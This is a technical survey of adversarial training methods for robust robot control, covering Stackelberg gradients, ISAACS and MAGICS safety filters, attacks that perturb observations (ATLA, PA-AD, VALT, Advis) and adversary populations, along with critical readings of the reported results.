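As an invented example, suppose one disturbance makes the task impossible, so the controller and the oracle both get 0, while another leaves the controller with 2 and the oracle with 10. At $\alpha=1$ the adversary chooses the first, because the controller gets less. At $\alpha=0.5$ the first is worth 0 to the adversary and the second is worth $-1+5=4$, so it chooses the second, which is difficult but solvable. The choice changes at $\alpha\approx0.83$.

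At $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary zero-sum game. At $\alpha=0.5$ the adversary maximises half the controller's *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the controller's return. At $\alpha=0$ the adversary ignores the controller and makes the task as easy as possible for the oracle.

With the changed objective, the second term of the gradient also remains after the adversary is fully trained. At the adversary's best response, $\alpha\nabla_LJ=(1-\alpha)\nabla_LV^*$, which is usually not zero when $\alpha<1$, so the ordinary gradient is still incomplete. The missing part favours controllers that steer the adversary towards conditions they handle well. This raises the return in the training game but may help little after deployment, because real wind and friction are not determined by $F$.

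Huang and colleagues state that if the adversary's best response is always unique, the controller's return at a leader–follower solution is at least its return at any Nash equilibrium. This is because the controller could commit to its Nash policy, and the adversary would then give its Nash reply. For $\alpha<1$, however, the leader–follower return is not the worst-case return, since the adversary is no longer trying only to hurt the controller.

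In each training round, the controller and the oracle each play episodes against the same adversary. The controller then takes a Stackelberg step, the adversary takes an ordinary gradient step on $F$, and the oracle trains for several steps until it stops improving. The controller and adversary therefore update at a 1:1 ratio, and the inner loop trains the oracle instead of the adversary.

The designer can fix $\alpha$ or let the program adjust it. To adjust it, the program finds the weighted average of the adversary's two gradients with the smallest length. Unless that average is zero, a small step along it improves both parts of the objective. A moving average keeps $\alpha$ from changing abruptly between rounds.

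### Comparing the updates

In the first test task, the controller drives a car that must merge onto a highway before the ramp ends. The adversary sets the aggressiveness of another car, which accelerates in proportion to that setting and cannot leave the middle lane. In the second task, LunarLander, the controller lands a simulated spacecraft by switching its engines on and off, while the adversary delays commands by 0 to 10 time steps.

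For each method, Huang and colleagues trained five controllers with different seeds and tested each one over 48 episodes. All methods used the same learning rate. The main paper presents the returns as plots, so the table describes the differences in words rather than numbers.

| Adversary's objective | Controller's update | Ratio | Return and stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | Ordinary gradient | – | Fast, stable training; poor returns in unfamiliar traffic |
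| Zero-sum | Ordinary gradient | 1:1 | Lower returns than the Stackelberg method under delays |
| Zero-sum | Ordinary gradient | 1:3 | On the highway, return at its minimum after about 20 iterations; lower returns under delays |
| Zero-sum | LOLA | – | Lower returns under delays |
| Mixed, $\alpha=0.5$ | Ordinary gradient | 1:1 | On LunarLander, less stable, with a larger spread |
| Mixed, $\alpha=0.5$ | Ordinary gradient | 1:3 | On LunarLander, less stable, with a larger spread |
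| Mixed, $\alpha=0.5$ | Stackelberg gradient | 1:1 | Best returns on both tasks; smallest spread |

On the highway, the zero-sum adversary with three updates per round learned to block the main lane before the controller could enter it, leaving the controller able only to drive to the end of the ramp. Blocking is optimal under the zero-sum objective if the adversary's budget allows it, so the 1:3 update ratio is not the underlying problem. Against a complete block, no small change to the controller raises its return, so its gradient vanishes. With a more effective schedule for the same game, the adversary would probably just learn to block earlier in training.

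With $\alpha=0.5$ and the Stackelberg gradient, the controller learned to enter the middle lane and then immediately move to the leftmost lane, out of the other car's way. Its mean return across aggressiveness levels from 0 to 10 was far higher than the 1:3 zero-sum method's, with much smaller variance. But the two methods differ in both objective and update, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

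The LunarLander runs vary the update and the objective separately. With the objective fixed at $\alpha=0.5$, switching from the Stackelberg gradient to either ordinary schedule made training less stable and the results more variable, so the gain in stability and consistency comes from the update. With the Stackelberg gradient fixed, $\alpha$ values of 0.4 and 0.5 gave robust controllers, 0 gave fragile ones, and 0.6 and 1 gave overly cautious ones. At $\alpha=1$ the oracle's term disappears, leaving the plain zero-sum game, and the controller was overly cautious even with the Stackelberg gradient. This suggests that the objective is the main source of the higher returns under delay.

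The useful range of $\alpha$ looks narrow, since 0.5 worked well and 0.6 did not. However, the version that sets $\alpha$ automatically performed about as well as the best fixed values. It's not clear how much of the advantage over LOLA comes from anticipating a full best response, because LOLA was run only with the zero-sum objective.

Huang and colleagues report that the Stackelberg gradient was more stable than training at either 1:1 or 1:3, but they don't rank the two ratios. They trace the ratio favouring the adversary to Tessler and colleagues, although Tessler and colleagues chose one favouring the controller on Hopper. Huang and colleagues tested their controllers with fixed delays and a sweep over aggressiveness, but didn't train a new adversary against the frozen controllers.

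### Safety filters trained against a disturbance

A robot can also keep its ordinary controller, the *task policy*, and add a safety controller that only prevents accidents. The task policy might make the robot walk towards a goal. A *safety filter* checks each action the task policy proposes and overrides the dangerous ones. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains the safety controller for such a filter against an adversary that represents simulator errors and outside forces.

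The return in this game is not a sum of rewards. A margin $g(x)$ measures how far state $x$ is from failure and is negative once the robot has failed. The controller's payoff is the smallest margin over the whole episode, so it can't make up for one fall by walking well afterwards. With $u$ as the control, $d$ as the disturbance and $f$ as the dynamics, the best guaranteed margin satisfies the *Isaacs equation*

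$$V(x)=\max_u\min_d\min\{g(x),\,V(f(x,u,d))\}.$$

From any state with $V(x)\ge0$, some controller can avoid failure against every allowed disturbance. The order of the operators lets the disturbance respond to the control at each time step.

ISAACS trains a critic to approximate this value, with a discount factor that makes learning easier. The controller takes one gradient step for every $\tau$ steps that the critic and the adversary take. This schedule makes the adversary a follower while the controller uses an ordinary gradient, without computing second derivatives.

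The method also keeps a limited set of earlier controllers and adversaries. At the start of each episode it draws an adversary from this set, choosing those with high win rates more often. This makes the controller less likely to specialise against the latest adversary. After each round of training, the method plays the stored policies against one another and removes the worst performers.

Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to solve the Isaacs equation numerically on a grid. They could therefore test the car against a computed worst-case disturbance instead of a learned one. The learned policy mostly worked well when used directly, but it led to some safety violations. The complete filter had none, though it was moderately cautious compared with the numerical solution.

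The complete filter adds a check to the learned policy. Before allowing a task action, it calculates a region that would contain the car under every allowed disturbance if the car took that action and then followed the safety policy. It accepts the action only if this region avoids all obstacles. Otherwise it uses the fallback plan it has already certified. The guarantee comes from this check, so it would hold even if adversarial training had produced a mediocre safety policy, though the filter would then have to intervene more often.

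### A critic that anticipates both players

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, come from the same Princeton group and move the leader–follower gradient to the critic. They treat training as a game of three players. The critic leads by choosing its weights $\omega$ to minimise its prediction error $E$. The controller follows, and the adversary moves last. If $a=(K,L)$ collects the weights of both policies and $J$ is now the critic's estimate of the return, the critic follows

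$$\frac{dE}{d\omega}=\nabla_\omega E-J_{\omega a}J_{aa}^{-1}\nabla_aE .$$

This is the earlier formula with the critic as leader. An ordinary critic fits its predictions to the current policies, which then change because the critic has changed. The second term accounts for that reaction. The controller still uses an ordinary gradient, without differentiating through the adversary's reply. Instead, the adversary has a larger step size, following Fiez and Ratliff's result on timescale separation.

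Wang and colleagues prove that training converges to a strict local leader–follower solution if it starts close enough to one and the ratio of the adversary's step size to the controller's is finite but large enough. The gradients must be Lipschitz, meaning that they cannot change arbitrarily fast, and their noise must average to zero. The step sizes must also decrease at a suitable rate, and the ratio of the critic's step size to the controller's must shrink to zero.

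These conditions are as hard to verify for a robot as Fiez and Ratliff's. The proof as written also assumes that the return curves downward in the controller's own weights at the solution. The solution of $x^2-5xy+y^2$ lacks that property, so the proof seems to cover local saddle points but not every leader–follower solution. The theorem is better evidence that the update is sensible than that a particular training run will succeed.

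The extra derivatives also make a critic step take about 5.5 times as long as an ordinary one with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy method, and about 10.5 times as long with soft actor-critic (SAC). Wang and colleagues reduced the SAC figure to 1.8 by approximating the second derivatives with products of first derivatives. The approximation error need not average to zero, so the theorem does not strictly apply to those runs.

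The simulated experiments compare three versions of each algorithm. The first gives all learners the same learning rate, the second gives the adversary a higher one, and the third adds the Stackelberg critic. Each controller then plays the adversaries from all three versions, in five sets of 100 games. On the pendulum, a controller wins if it swings the rod upright in time and keeps it there. On Half Cheetah, the adversary twists the robot's paws while the controller tries to run. The table gives each controller's lowest average score against the three adversaries.

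| Task and algorithm | Equal learning rates | Faster adversary | Faster adversary and Stackelberg critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, A2C (wins) | 53.0% | 36.4% | 67.4% |
| Pendulum, SAC (wins) | 60.25% | 51.5% | 63.25% |
| Half Cheetah, A2C (return) | 336 | 285 | 968 |
| Half Cheetah, SAC (return) | 990 | 1,207 | 1,444 |

Using a faster adversary without the Stackelberg critic lowered the score in three of the four rows. The theory allows this because it covers only whether training settles near a solution, not how good that solution is. Adding the critic produced the best controller in all four. The improvement is large with A2C but small for SAC on the pendulum, where the 3-point lead over equal learning rates is about the size of the sampling error.

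Scores also varied considerably between runs. The A2C controller with the Stackelberg critic scored 972 ± 289 on Half Cheetah against its own adversary, and the SAC version scored 1,444 ± 143. One A2C controller recovered from being tipped forward by turning the fall into a roll, while a controller trained with equal rates ended up on its back, moving its feet without getting up.

Wang and colleagues argue that their method also produces stronger adversaries. The A2C results on the pendulum don't support this very well, because the controller trained with equal learning rates won 59.6 percent of its games against the full method's adversary but only 53.0 percent against the adversary it had trained with. None of these opponents trained from scratch against a frozen controller, so the scores are fairly loose upper bounds on worst-case performance.

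The hardware test used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 joint motors, whose model has 36 state variables. Wang and colleagues trained MAGICS and ISAACS in simulation for 1.5 million steps, with pulling forces of up to 50 newtons. A person then tugged the real robot from different angles. The robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds with MAGICS, despite a peak force above 120 newtons, but fell with ISAACS under forces that peaked below 120 newtons.

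This result is encouraging because the force was more than twice the training limit and the test used a real robot. But a person cannot apply the same sequence of tugs twice, and Wang and colleagues give no success rate over repeated trials. Both policies also ran inside a filter that uses the critic to determine when to intervene, so the advantage may come partly from a critic that detects danger earlier as well as from a controller that recovers better.

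### Anticipating the disturbance at run time

In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the controller continues to anticipate the adversary's reaction after training. The group again gives the adversary a higher learning rate, and the adversary now sees the controller's action before choosing its own. The paper relies on the MAGICS convergence theorem, but the training procedure it describes includes only the faster adversary, not the Stackelberg critic.

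An adversary from this joint training knows how to attack one controller. The filter may choose quite different actions, against which that adversary could be weak. Oh and colleagues therefore train the adversary further, against controllers saved during several runs with different random seeds. The result is a network $\hat d(x,u)$ that predicts the most harmful disturbance for any state and action. At every time step, the filter picks the action $u$ closest to the one the task policy proposed, subject to

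$$Q(x,u,\hat d(x,u))\ge\beta(V(x)).$$

Here $Q$ is the margin that remains after this action and disturbance if both sides then play optimally, and $\beta$ sets how much of the current margin the step must preserve. This lets the filter make small corrections early, whereas a switching filter leaves the task policy's actions unchanged until the last moment and then replaces them entirely.

In simulation, a Go2 robot had to walk forward while the adversary pushed anywhere on its torso with up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the new filter, in 38 percent with a switching filter and in 16 percent with no filter. With only 50 trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the new filter's failure rate is still nearly 6 percent.

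The comparison also favours the new filter because the adversary in the test is the same network that the filter uses to predict disturbances. A fresh adversary trained against the frozen filter might find pushes that $\hat d$ misses. Oh and colleagues ran a test of this kind on an inverted pendulum, where they could compute the worst disturbance for each filter numerically. The new filter stayed safe in all 20 trials, which started near the edge of the region it classified as safe. That region was almost as large as the true safe region. Two simpler hand-designed filters also passed all their trials, but within much smaller regions.

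## Adversaries that falsify what the controller observes

A robot can fall because its sensors are wrong, even if nothing pushes it. To prepare a controller for this, a designer can let the adversary change the readings the controller receives, but not the robot's body or motors. If the true state is $s$, the adversary reports $\hat s$, and the controller draws its action from $K(a\mid\hat s)$. The simulator then computes the next state from that action and the true $s$. The budget $\epsilon$ limits how much the adversary can change each reading at every time step, so that $\lVert\hat s-s\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$.

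A false reading does harm only through the action the controller takes in response. Designers can therefore also defend the controller by making its policy smooth, which doesn't work against an adversary that applies forces. The practical question is how much protection alternating training adds to a smooth policy.

### What each learner faces

Suppose the controller is frozen. The adversary picks a false reading, the controller turns it into an action, and the simulator moves to a new state. From the adversary's side, the probability of reaching state $s'$ is

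$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a K(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a),$$

and its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. This is an ordinary decision problem, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the optimal adversary. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. Their adversary network outputs a change to each reading, and the program clips the changes to the budget. The adversary only needs to run the controller, not to see its weights or gradients. Against ordinary PPO controllers, it made the simulated Ant and HalfCheetah run backwards, with returns of $-872$ and $-660$. The strongest earlier attack had left them with 268 and 489.

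When the adversary is frozen, the controller's problem is harder if the adversary falsifies observations than if it applies forces. Against a frozen force adversary, the controller still observes the true state, and the pushes are part of the physics. When the observations are false, the problem becomes *partially observable*, so the best action can depend on everything the controller has observed and done so far.

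In a corridor where the controller should step right in cell 3 and left in cell 5, an adversary that may report any neighbouring cell can report cell 4 in both cases. A controller that uses only the current reading must behave identically in both cells. A controller that also stores its starting cell and past steps can work out that it is in cell 3 after starting in cell 2 and stepping right once.

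Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on a small grid with a goal and traps, using tables instead of neural networks. The controller that was optimal without an adversary repeatedly walked into a trap once the adversary could report a neighbouring cell as the controller's position. A solver for partially observable problems found a controller with eight memory states that achieved an almost perfect return against the same adversary. Since no network was involved, the first controller's weakness came from its policy itself.

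Such solvers can't handle a walking robot, so Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM (long short-term memory) for the controller. An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries information from one time step to the next. This memory complicates the adversary's problem. The formula above assumes that the controller's action depends only on its current reading, but a recurrent controller's action also depends on its memory, which the adversary does not observe. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the adversary an LSTM as well when testing these controllers.

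### Alternating training with learned adversaries

Zhang and colleagues call their schedule ATLA, for alternating training with learned adversaries. The controller and adversary take turns as usual, with the controller going first and each learning from its own batch of episodes. The algorithm allows several updates per turn, but they always used a 1:1 update ratio and did not tune it. Each update is a whole PPO pass over a batch, usually with many gradient steps, so these turns are longer than the single steps in the two-variable games. The controller and its value estimate both learn from the false readings. Giving them the true state during training made the results worse.

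The update ratio stayed fixed, but the relative speed of the two players varied because a small search chose the adversary's learning rate separately for each robot and network type. The chosen rate ranged from a fifth of the controller's rate, for the feedforward networks on Ant, to ten times the controller's rate, for the recurrent networks on Hopper. The search did not consistently favour a fast adversary, although the theory of timescale separation does.

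ATLA agents trained for 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, while ordinary PPO agents trained for 2 million. On Ant, both trained for 10 million. The extra training probably doesn't explain ATLA's robustness, since Zhang and colleagues report that training PPO for longer didn't change its returns under strong attacks.

They also combined ATLA with a *smoothness penalty* from earlier work. The penalty adds

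$$\kappa\max_{\hat s:\,\lVert\hat s-s\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} D\bigl(K(\cdot\mid s),K(\cdot\mid\hat s)\bigr)$$

to the training loss, where $D$ measures the difference between two action distributions and $\kappa$ sets the penalty's weight. It looks for the false reading that changes the current action most, without asking whether that change would hurt the robot later.

The budgets were 0.05 for Walker2D, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant, and later papers mostly kept them. The tests used six kinds of attack, from random noise to a post-training adversary. One attack, Robust Sarsa, trains a value estimate for the frozen controller, then searches for readings that lead to low-valued actions. For each controller, Zhang and colleagues trained 30 such value estimates and 100 to 200 post-training adversaries, and kept the lowest average return over 50 episodes.

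They trained 21 controllers per method, ranked them by their lowest return under four of the weaker attacks, and selected the median one. They tested only this controller against the post-training adversaries. Selecting the median keeps a lucky run from representing the method. But the median controller under the weaker attacks may not be the median under the strongest, and the reported standard deviations measure variation across 50 episodes of one controller, not across training runs.

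### Alternation, smoothness and memory

The table gives the lowest average return that any of the attacks produced.

| Controller | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, feedforward | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PPO, recurrent | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| Smoothness penalty, feedforward | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| Alternation, feedforward | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
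| Alternation, recurrent | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| Alternation and penalty, recurrent | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Alternation raised the return on every robot with both types of network. The gains ranged from 340 on Hopper to 2,830 on HalfCheetah with feedforward networks, and from 440 to 3,371 on the same robots with recurrent ones. Without alternating training, memory added less than 400 on three robots and lowered the return on HalfCheetah. After alternating training, a recurrent controller beat a feedforward one by 248 to 1,006. Memory probably helped more in this case because a controller is unlikely to learn to use it to detect false readings if its training contains none.

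With feedforward networks, however, the smoothness penalty alone beat alternation alone on all four robots. The difference was largest on Ant, where the adversary can falsify 111 readings, compared with 11 to 17 on the other robots. The paper's text claims that alternation did better on Hopper and Walker2D, but its printed numbers support that only for the recurrent version.

Adding the penalty to recurrent alternation gave the best result on every robot, though the gain was only 20 on Walker2D, compared with 3,049 on Ant. The experiment didn't include a recurrent controller trained with the penalty but without an adversary, so it doesn't show how much alternation contributed to the best scores. Some evidence suggests that the penalty alone would not have been enough on Hopper. Feedforward controllers trained with larger penalty weights never matched the ATLA controllers, and at the largest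 weight the undisturbed return fell to 1,436, less than half of ordinary PPO's.

The penalty in the combined method may also have been weaker than intended. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found an error in the original code for the penalty, which they say later codebases inherited. ATLA's code builds on that original code. For recurrent networks, the program searches for the worst reading in two small steps from the true reading. The slope there is zero, so the search needs random noise to get started, and the error made the noise much too small. A larger $\kappa$ may have made up for some of this.

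Alternation also needs a strong enough adversary. Zhang and colleagues tested an older method that trains the controller against false readings computed from the critic's gradient. Controllers trained this way had a worst return of 291 on Hopper and 733 on Walker2D, both lower than with no adversarial training.

### A cheaper adversary, and controllers that adapt to their attacker

ATLA's adversary has to learn a separate change for every reading. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces an attack called PA-AD, which splits this work into two parts. A learned "director" takes the true state and outputs a target action for the controller. An "actor", which is not learned, then uses gradients to find false readings within the budget that push the controller toward that action. On Ant, the director outputs 8 numbers, while ATLA's adversary outputs 111. Unlike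 ATLA's adversary, PA-AD needs access to the controller's weights.

Sun and colleagues prove that for any frozen controller, some optimal adversary always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in its chosen direction. The director therefore only has to learn which direction to choose, and an optimal director forms an optimal adversary when paired with an actor that solves its own problem exactly. In practice the actor usually takes a single gradient step, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

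PA-AD was a stronger attack than ATLA's adversary against ordinary PPO controllers on three of the four robots. It reduced Ant's return to $-2{,}580$ and Hopper's to 160, but it reduced HalfCheetah's only to $-356$, while ATLA's adversary reduced it to $-660$. PA-AD also took 20 to 24 percent less time to train on the three robots for which Sun and colleagues give both times, and it was easier to tune. On Walker2D, only one of 216 settings for ATLA's adversary brought the return below 2,000, while about a fifth of PA-AD's settings did.

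PA-ATLA is ATLA with its training adversary replaced by PA-AD. Sun and colleagues tested controllers trained with each method against both attackers, using the version of ATLA with memory and the smoothness penalty.

| Robot | ATLA controller, ATLA's attacker | ATLA controller, PA-AD | PA-ATLA controller, ATLA's attacker | PA-ATLA controller, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
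| Walker2D | 3,663 | 1,224 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,058 | 2,576 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 220 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Each controller does better than the other against the type of attacker it was trained against. Sun and colleagues conclude that alternating training may adapt a controller to one type of attacker. But the effect is uneven, as ATLA leads by at most 243 against its own attacker, while PA-ATLA leads by between 1,024 and 2,766 against PA-AD. Training against the stronger attacker therefore seems to protect against the weaker one, but not the other way round.

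The Ant result also shows that a controller's true worst-case return can be far below the lowest return found in testing. ATLA's 3,765 was the lowest return from six kinds of attack, including more than a hundred post-training adversaries, but a new kind of attack reduced the return to 220.

Zhang and colleagues' earlier results show a similar pattern. Robust Sarsa did more damage than their learned adversary in 4 of the 12 tests on alternately trained controllers, but in only 1 of the 16 tests on other controllers. The alternately trained controllers had been trained against the same kind of learned adversary that later tested them, so a test adversary can miss a weakness if it searches the same way as the one used in training.

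Sun and colleagues also repeated the comparison with half the training steps or fewer. PA-ATLA still did better than ATLA against PA-AD on every robot, and on Walker2D and Ant it now also did better against ATLA's own attacker. This supports their claim that PA-AD's faster learning helps when training time is short.

### Computing the adversary from the controller's critic

Both versions of ATLA train two policies, and each policy needs its own episodes. Nakanishi and colleagues remove the second set of episodes with VALT (virtual alternative training), a method built on soft actor-critic (SAC).

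Against a frozen controller, the adversary's value is the controller's value with the sign reversed, so one critic can serve both players. For each false reading, the program asks what the controller would do and how the critic rates that action in the true state:

$$V(s,\hat s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim K(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

The full version adds a bonus for random actions, as SAC normally does. The adversary then favours readings with a low $V$. In the version called VALT-SOFT, it chooses readings with probability proportional to

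$$p(\hat s\mid s)\,e^{-V(s,\hat s)/\alpha},$$

where $p$ is uniform over the readings within the budget. Suppose that only two false readings are possible, with values 10 and 8. At $\alpha=1$, the adversary picks the more harmful one 88 percent of the time, but at $\alpha=10$ it does so only 55 percent of the time. The parameter $\alpha$ thus controls how close the adversary is to the worst case. VALT-EPS, the other version, mixes random readings with the worst one that a gradient search can find.

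Reusing old data works better here than with an adversary that applies forces. The false reading affects the physics only through the controller's action, so a stored transition stays valid whatever the adversary was reporting. When the critic learns from that transition, the program recomputes what the current adversary would report in the next state. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that this evaluation converges for a frozen controller, but the proof does not cover training in which both the controller and the adversary change.

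Some of the stored data must still come from episodes with false readings. A half-and-half mix generally worked well. On Ant, using only false readings ruined VALT-SOFT's training because the value estimates became too pessimistic.

The next table gives the lowest return under any of eight attacks for the median controller of each method. Seven of the attacks were the same for every controller, and the eighth used whichever value estimate the controller's own algorithm had learned. Environment steps, in millions, are in brackets.

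| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with smoothness penalty | 2,839 (5) | 1,528 (5) | 281 (5) | 3,196 (10) |
| ATLA | 3,504 (10) | 1,806 (10) | 2,359 (10) | 2,408 (20) |
| PA-ATLA | 3,235 (10) | 1,020 (10) | 1,625 (10) | 2,700 (20) |
| SAC with smoothness penalty | 2,026 (1) | 2,947 (0.5) | 5,180 (1.5) | 68 (3) |
| SAC controller alternating with PPO adversary | 1,823 (6) | 3,198 (5.5) | 1,343 (6.5) | −354 (13) |
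| VALT-EPS | 4,647 (1) | 3,212 (0.5) | 3,442 (1.5) | 1,487 (3) |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 (1) | 2,986 (0.5) | 4,981 (1.5) | 2,757 (3) |

VALT used between about a seventh and a twentieth as many steps as ATLA, mostly because it uses SAC, which needs far fewer steps than PPO even without an adversary. The row that alternates a SAC controller with a PPO adversary better shows how many steps alternation adds. Its totals are each 5 or 10 million steps above plain SAC's, so the adversary used most of the simulator time.

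That row also helps to answer the question that the ATLA experiments left open. On HalfCheetah and Ant, both SAC methods include the smoothness penalty, and adding an alternating adversary slightly lowered the worst return. In the three like-for-like comparisons among the PPO methods, alternation helped on HalfCheetah and Hopper but hurt on Ant. Across these five comparisons, alternation did not reliably improve on the penalty alone. Each result comes from one median controller tested over 20 episodes, so differences of a few hundred in return may not mean much.

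PA-ATLA's advantage over ATLA did not hold up well in this retest either. It had a lower worst return on every robot except Ant.

Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that alternation underperforms because the saddle point is sharp and reaching it requires carefully balancing the two learners' speeds. VALT's randomised adversary smooths the objective, which could stabilise training. The experiments don't test this explanation separately, because VALT also recomputes its adversary from the critic instead of training a second policy. SAC with the penalty alone did better than VALT on Walker2D, and PPO with the penalty did better on Ant.

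### A gradual budget, and training without an adversary

Andam and colleagues rewrote ATLA and changed its schedule. In the controller's episodes, the budget rises from zero to its full value over the first 75 percent of training, but the adversary trains at the full budget from the start. Andam and colleagues call the gradual increase important for convergence and note that the original code did not use one, but they report no run without it.

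If the budget rises steadily, a HalfCheetah controller halfway through training faces readings falsified by up to 0.10 instead of 0.15. In one version of the code, the adversary outputs a direction and the program multiplies it by the current budget, so the controller faces scaled-down copies of full-strength attacks. This gives an untrained controller a chance to learn to walk, while the limit on the adversary's unscaled output stays the same throughout. But the best attack at full strength may not be the best one at a third of that strength, so the controller may train against a poor adversary early on.

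Their own method, Advis, has no adversary to train. The program first computes bounds on the controller's output over all readings within the budget. It then revises the probability of every action that the controller took in its ordinary episodes. If the action turned out better than expected, the program assigns it the lowest probability that the bounds allow, and if it turned out worse, the highest. Write $K_{\text{wc}}$ for these revised probabilities and $K_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that collected the data. The weight

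$$\rho_t=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{K_{\text{wc}}(a_k\mid s_k)}{K_{\text{old}}(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

then turns the recorded rewards into an estimate of the return under attack. This is *importance sampling*, which uses data from one policy to estimate how another would perform. The training loss rewards a high estimate or penalises a large gap between it and the ordinary return.

A product of many ratios can become extremely large or small. If each ratio were 0.9, the weight after 100 steps would be about 0.00003. Andam and colleagues therefore compute the weights over short stretches of an episode, use estimators with lower variance and raise the budget gradually. Their description of the estimators as unbiased or consistent seems too strong for the worst case. The program picks the worst output separately for each action, so the revised probabilities need not add up to one, and there may be no single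 adversary that produces them.

Every method in the comparison used 2 million training steps, the same feedforward network and no added smoothness penalty. The table shows the lowest return under any attack. The last column gives the training time on HalfCheetah as a multiple of ordinary PPO's.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty alone | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 | 1.9 |
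| ATLA | 343 | 869 | 222 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,934 | 615 | 1,624 | 3.9 |
| Advis | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 | 1.4 |

The time for Advis comes from a run with a batch size close to the other methods'. The main version of Advis collected data from five simulators in parallel instead of two and took 0.7 times as long as PPO. PA-ATLA was the slowest method, and more than half of its time went into collecting data, probably because the attack needs a gradient calculation at every time step. So an adversary that learns from fewer steps does not necessarily make training faster.

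Advis had the best worst-case return on all three robots but lost some undisturbed performance. On Hopper, its undisturbed return was 2,600, compared with 3,261 for ATLA. The 2-million-step limit probably hurt ATLA more than the other methods, since Zhang and colleagues had found that training with an adversary needs more steps to converge and had used 5 million. The results therefore show only that alternation does badly in a short training run without memory or a smoothness penalty.

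The tests used an unusually large number of learned attackers, 2,328 for each controller. Andam and colleagues found that attacker settings that worked best against one defence were often ineffective against another, so testing with a few fixed settings can make a controller look more robust than it is. On Walker2D, the PA-ATLA controller kept a return of 3,737 against PA-AD and 4,701 against ATLA's attacker, but Robust Sarsa reduced it to 1,624. Running the attacks on six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot.

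## Training against many adversaries instead of one

In alternating training, a controller can lose to an adversary it has already learned to beat, because it trains against only the latest adversary and is not rewarded for keeping its defence against earlier ones. Several groups therefore train the controller against a collection of adversaries, or look for a random mixture of policies instead of a single best one.

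### Forgetting in rock–paper–scissors

Suppose the controller and the adversary play rock–paper–scissors and take turns training to completion. The controller's return is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. If the controller starts with rock, the adversary learns paper. The controller then learns scissors, the adversary rock, the controller paper and the adversary scissors. The controller then goes back to rock, which loses to paper, the first adversary it learned to beat. Training can repeat this cycle forever, much as the pair circled the solution in the game $f=xy$.

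The history of the run is more useful than its last policy. The controller plays rock, paper and scissors once each per loop, so each one's share of the history approaches one third. A controller that picks among the three at random with equal probability has an expected return of 0 against any adversary, while each fixed choice has a worst-case return of −1. A random choice among policies is called a *mixed strategy*. Every game with finitely many policies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, even if it has no saddle point in single policies.

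Averaging the loop works here only because the game is symmetrical. If a win with rock counts double for either player, the loop stays the same and each move's share still approaches one third, but the equilibrium is now half paper, a quarter rock and a quarter scissors. An adversary that always plays rock gains an average of a third of a point per game against the even mixture. *Fictitious play* corrects this by training each player against the average of all the opponent's past policies instead of the latest one. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

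### Wind from two sides

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) describes the same problem for a robot that walks east while the adversary supplies a wind from the north or south. A controller trained against a north wind leans north, and it may keep leaning that way when the wind stops or reverses.

In a toy version, the controller chooses a lean $x$ between −1 and 1, the adversary chooses a wind $w$ of either −1 or 1, and the cost is $(x-w)^2$. If each fully optimizes in turn, the controller matches the wind and the adversary then reverses it, so the cost alternates between 0 and 4. Against an even mixture of the two winds, the average cost is $x^2+1$, which is lowest when the controller stands upright at $x=0$. The cost there is 1 for either wind, and every other lean has a higher worst-case cost.

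A standard adversary network cannot represent this mixture because it draws each force from a normal distribution whose mean it computes from the current state. If the spread is small, the controller can predict the force and counteract it. If the spread is large, successive pushes mostly cancel each other. Neither case prepares the controller for a strong wind that lasts a whole episode and could come from either side.

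### A population of adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues start with $n$ adversaries whose networks have different random weights. At the start of each episode, the program draws one of them with equal probability. The controller learns from every episode, while each adversary learns only from those it played. All the networks then update from the same batch, so this is a simultaneous schedule. The objective is

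$$\max_K\;\min_{L_1,\dots,L_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J(K,L_i).$$

If the adversaries were perfect, a population would work no better than a single adversary, because each term in the objective depends on only one adversary and would fall to the same worst-case return $W(K)$. The population can help only because real adversaries get stuck on different, imperfect attacks. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting weights and gradient noise to keep the adversaries different, and add nothing to the objective for this purpose. They acknowledge that they have no compelling theory of why the method works.

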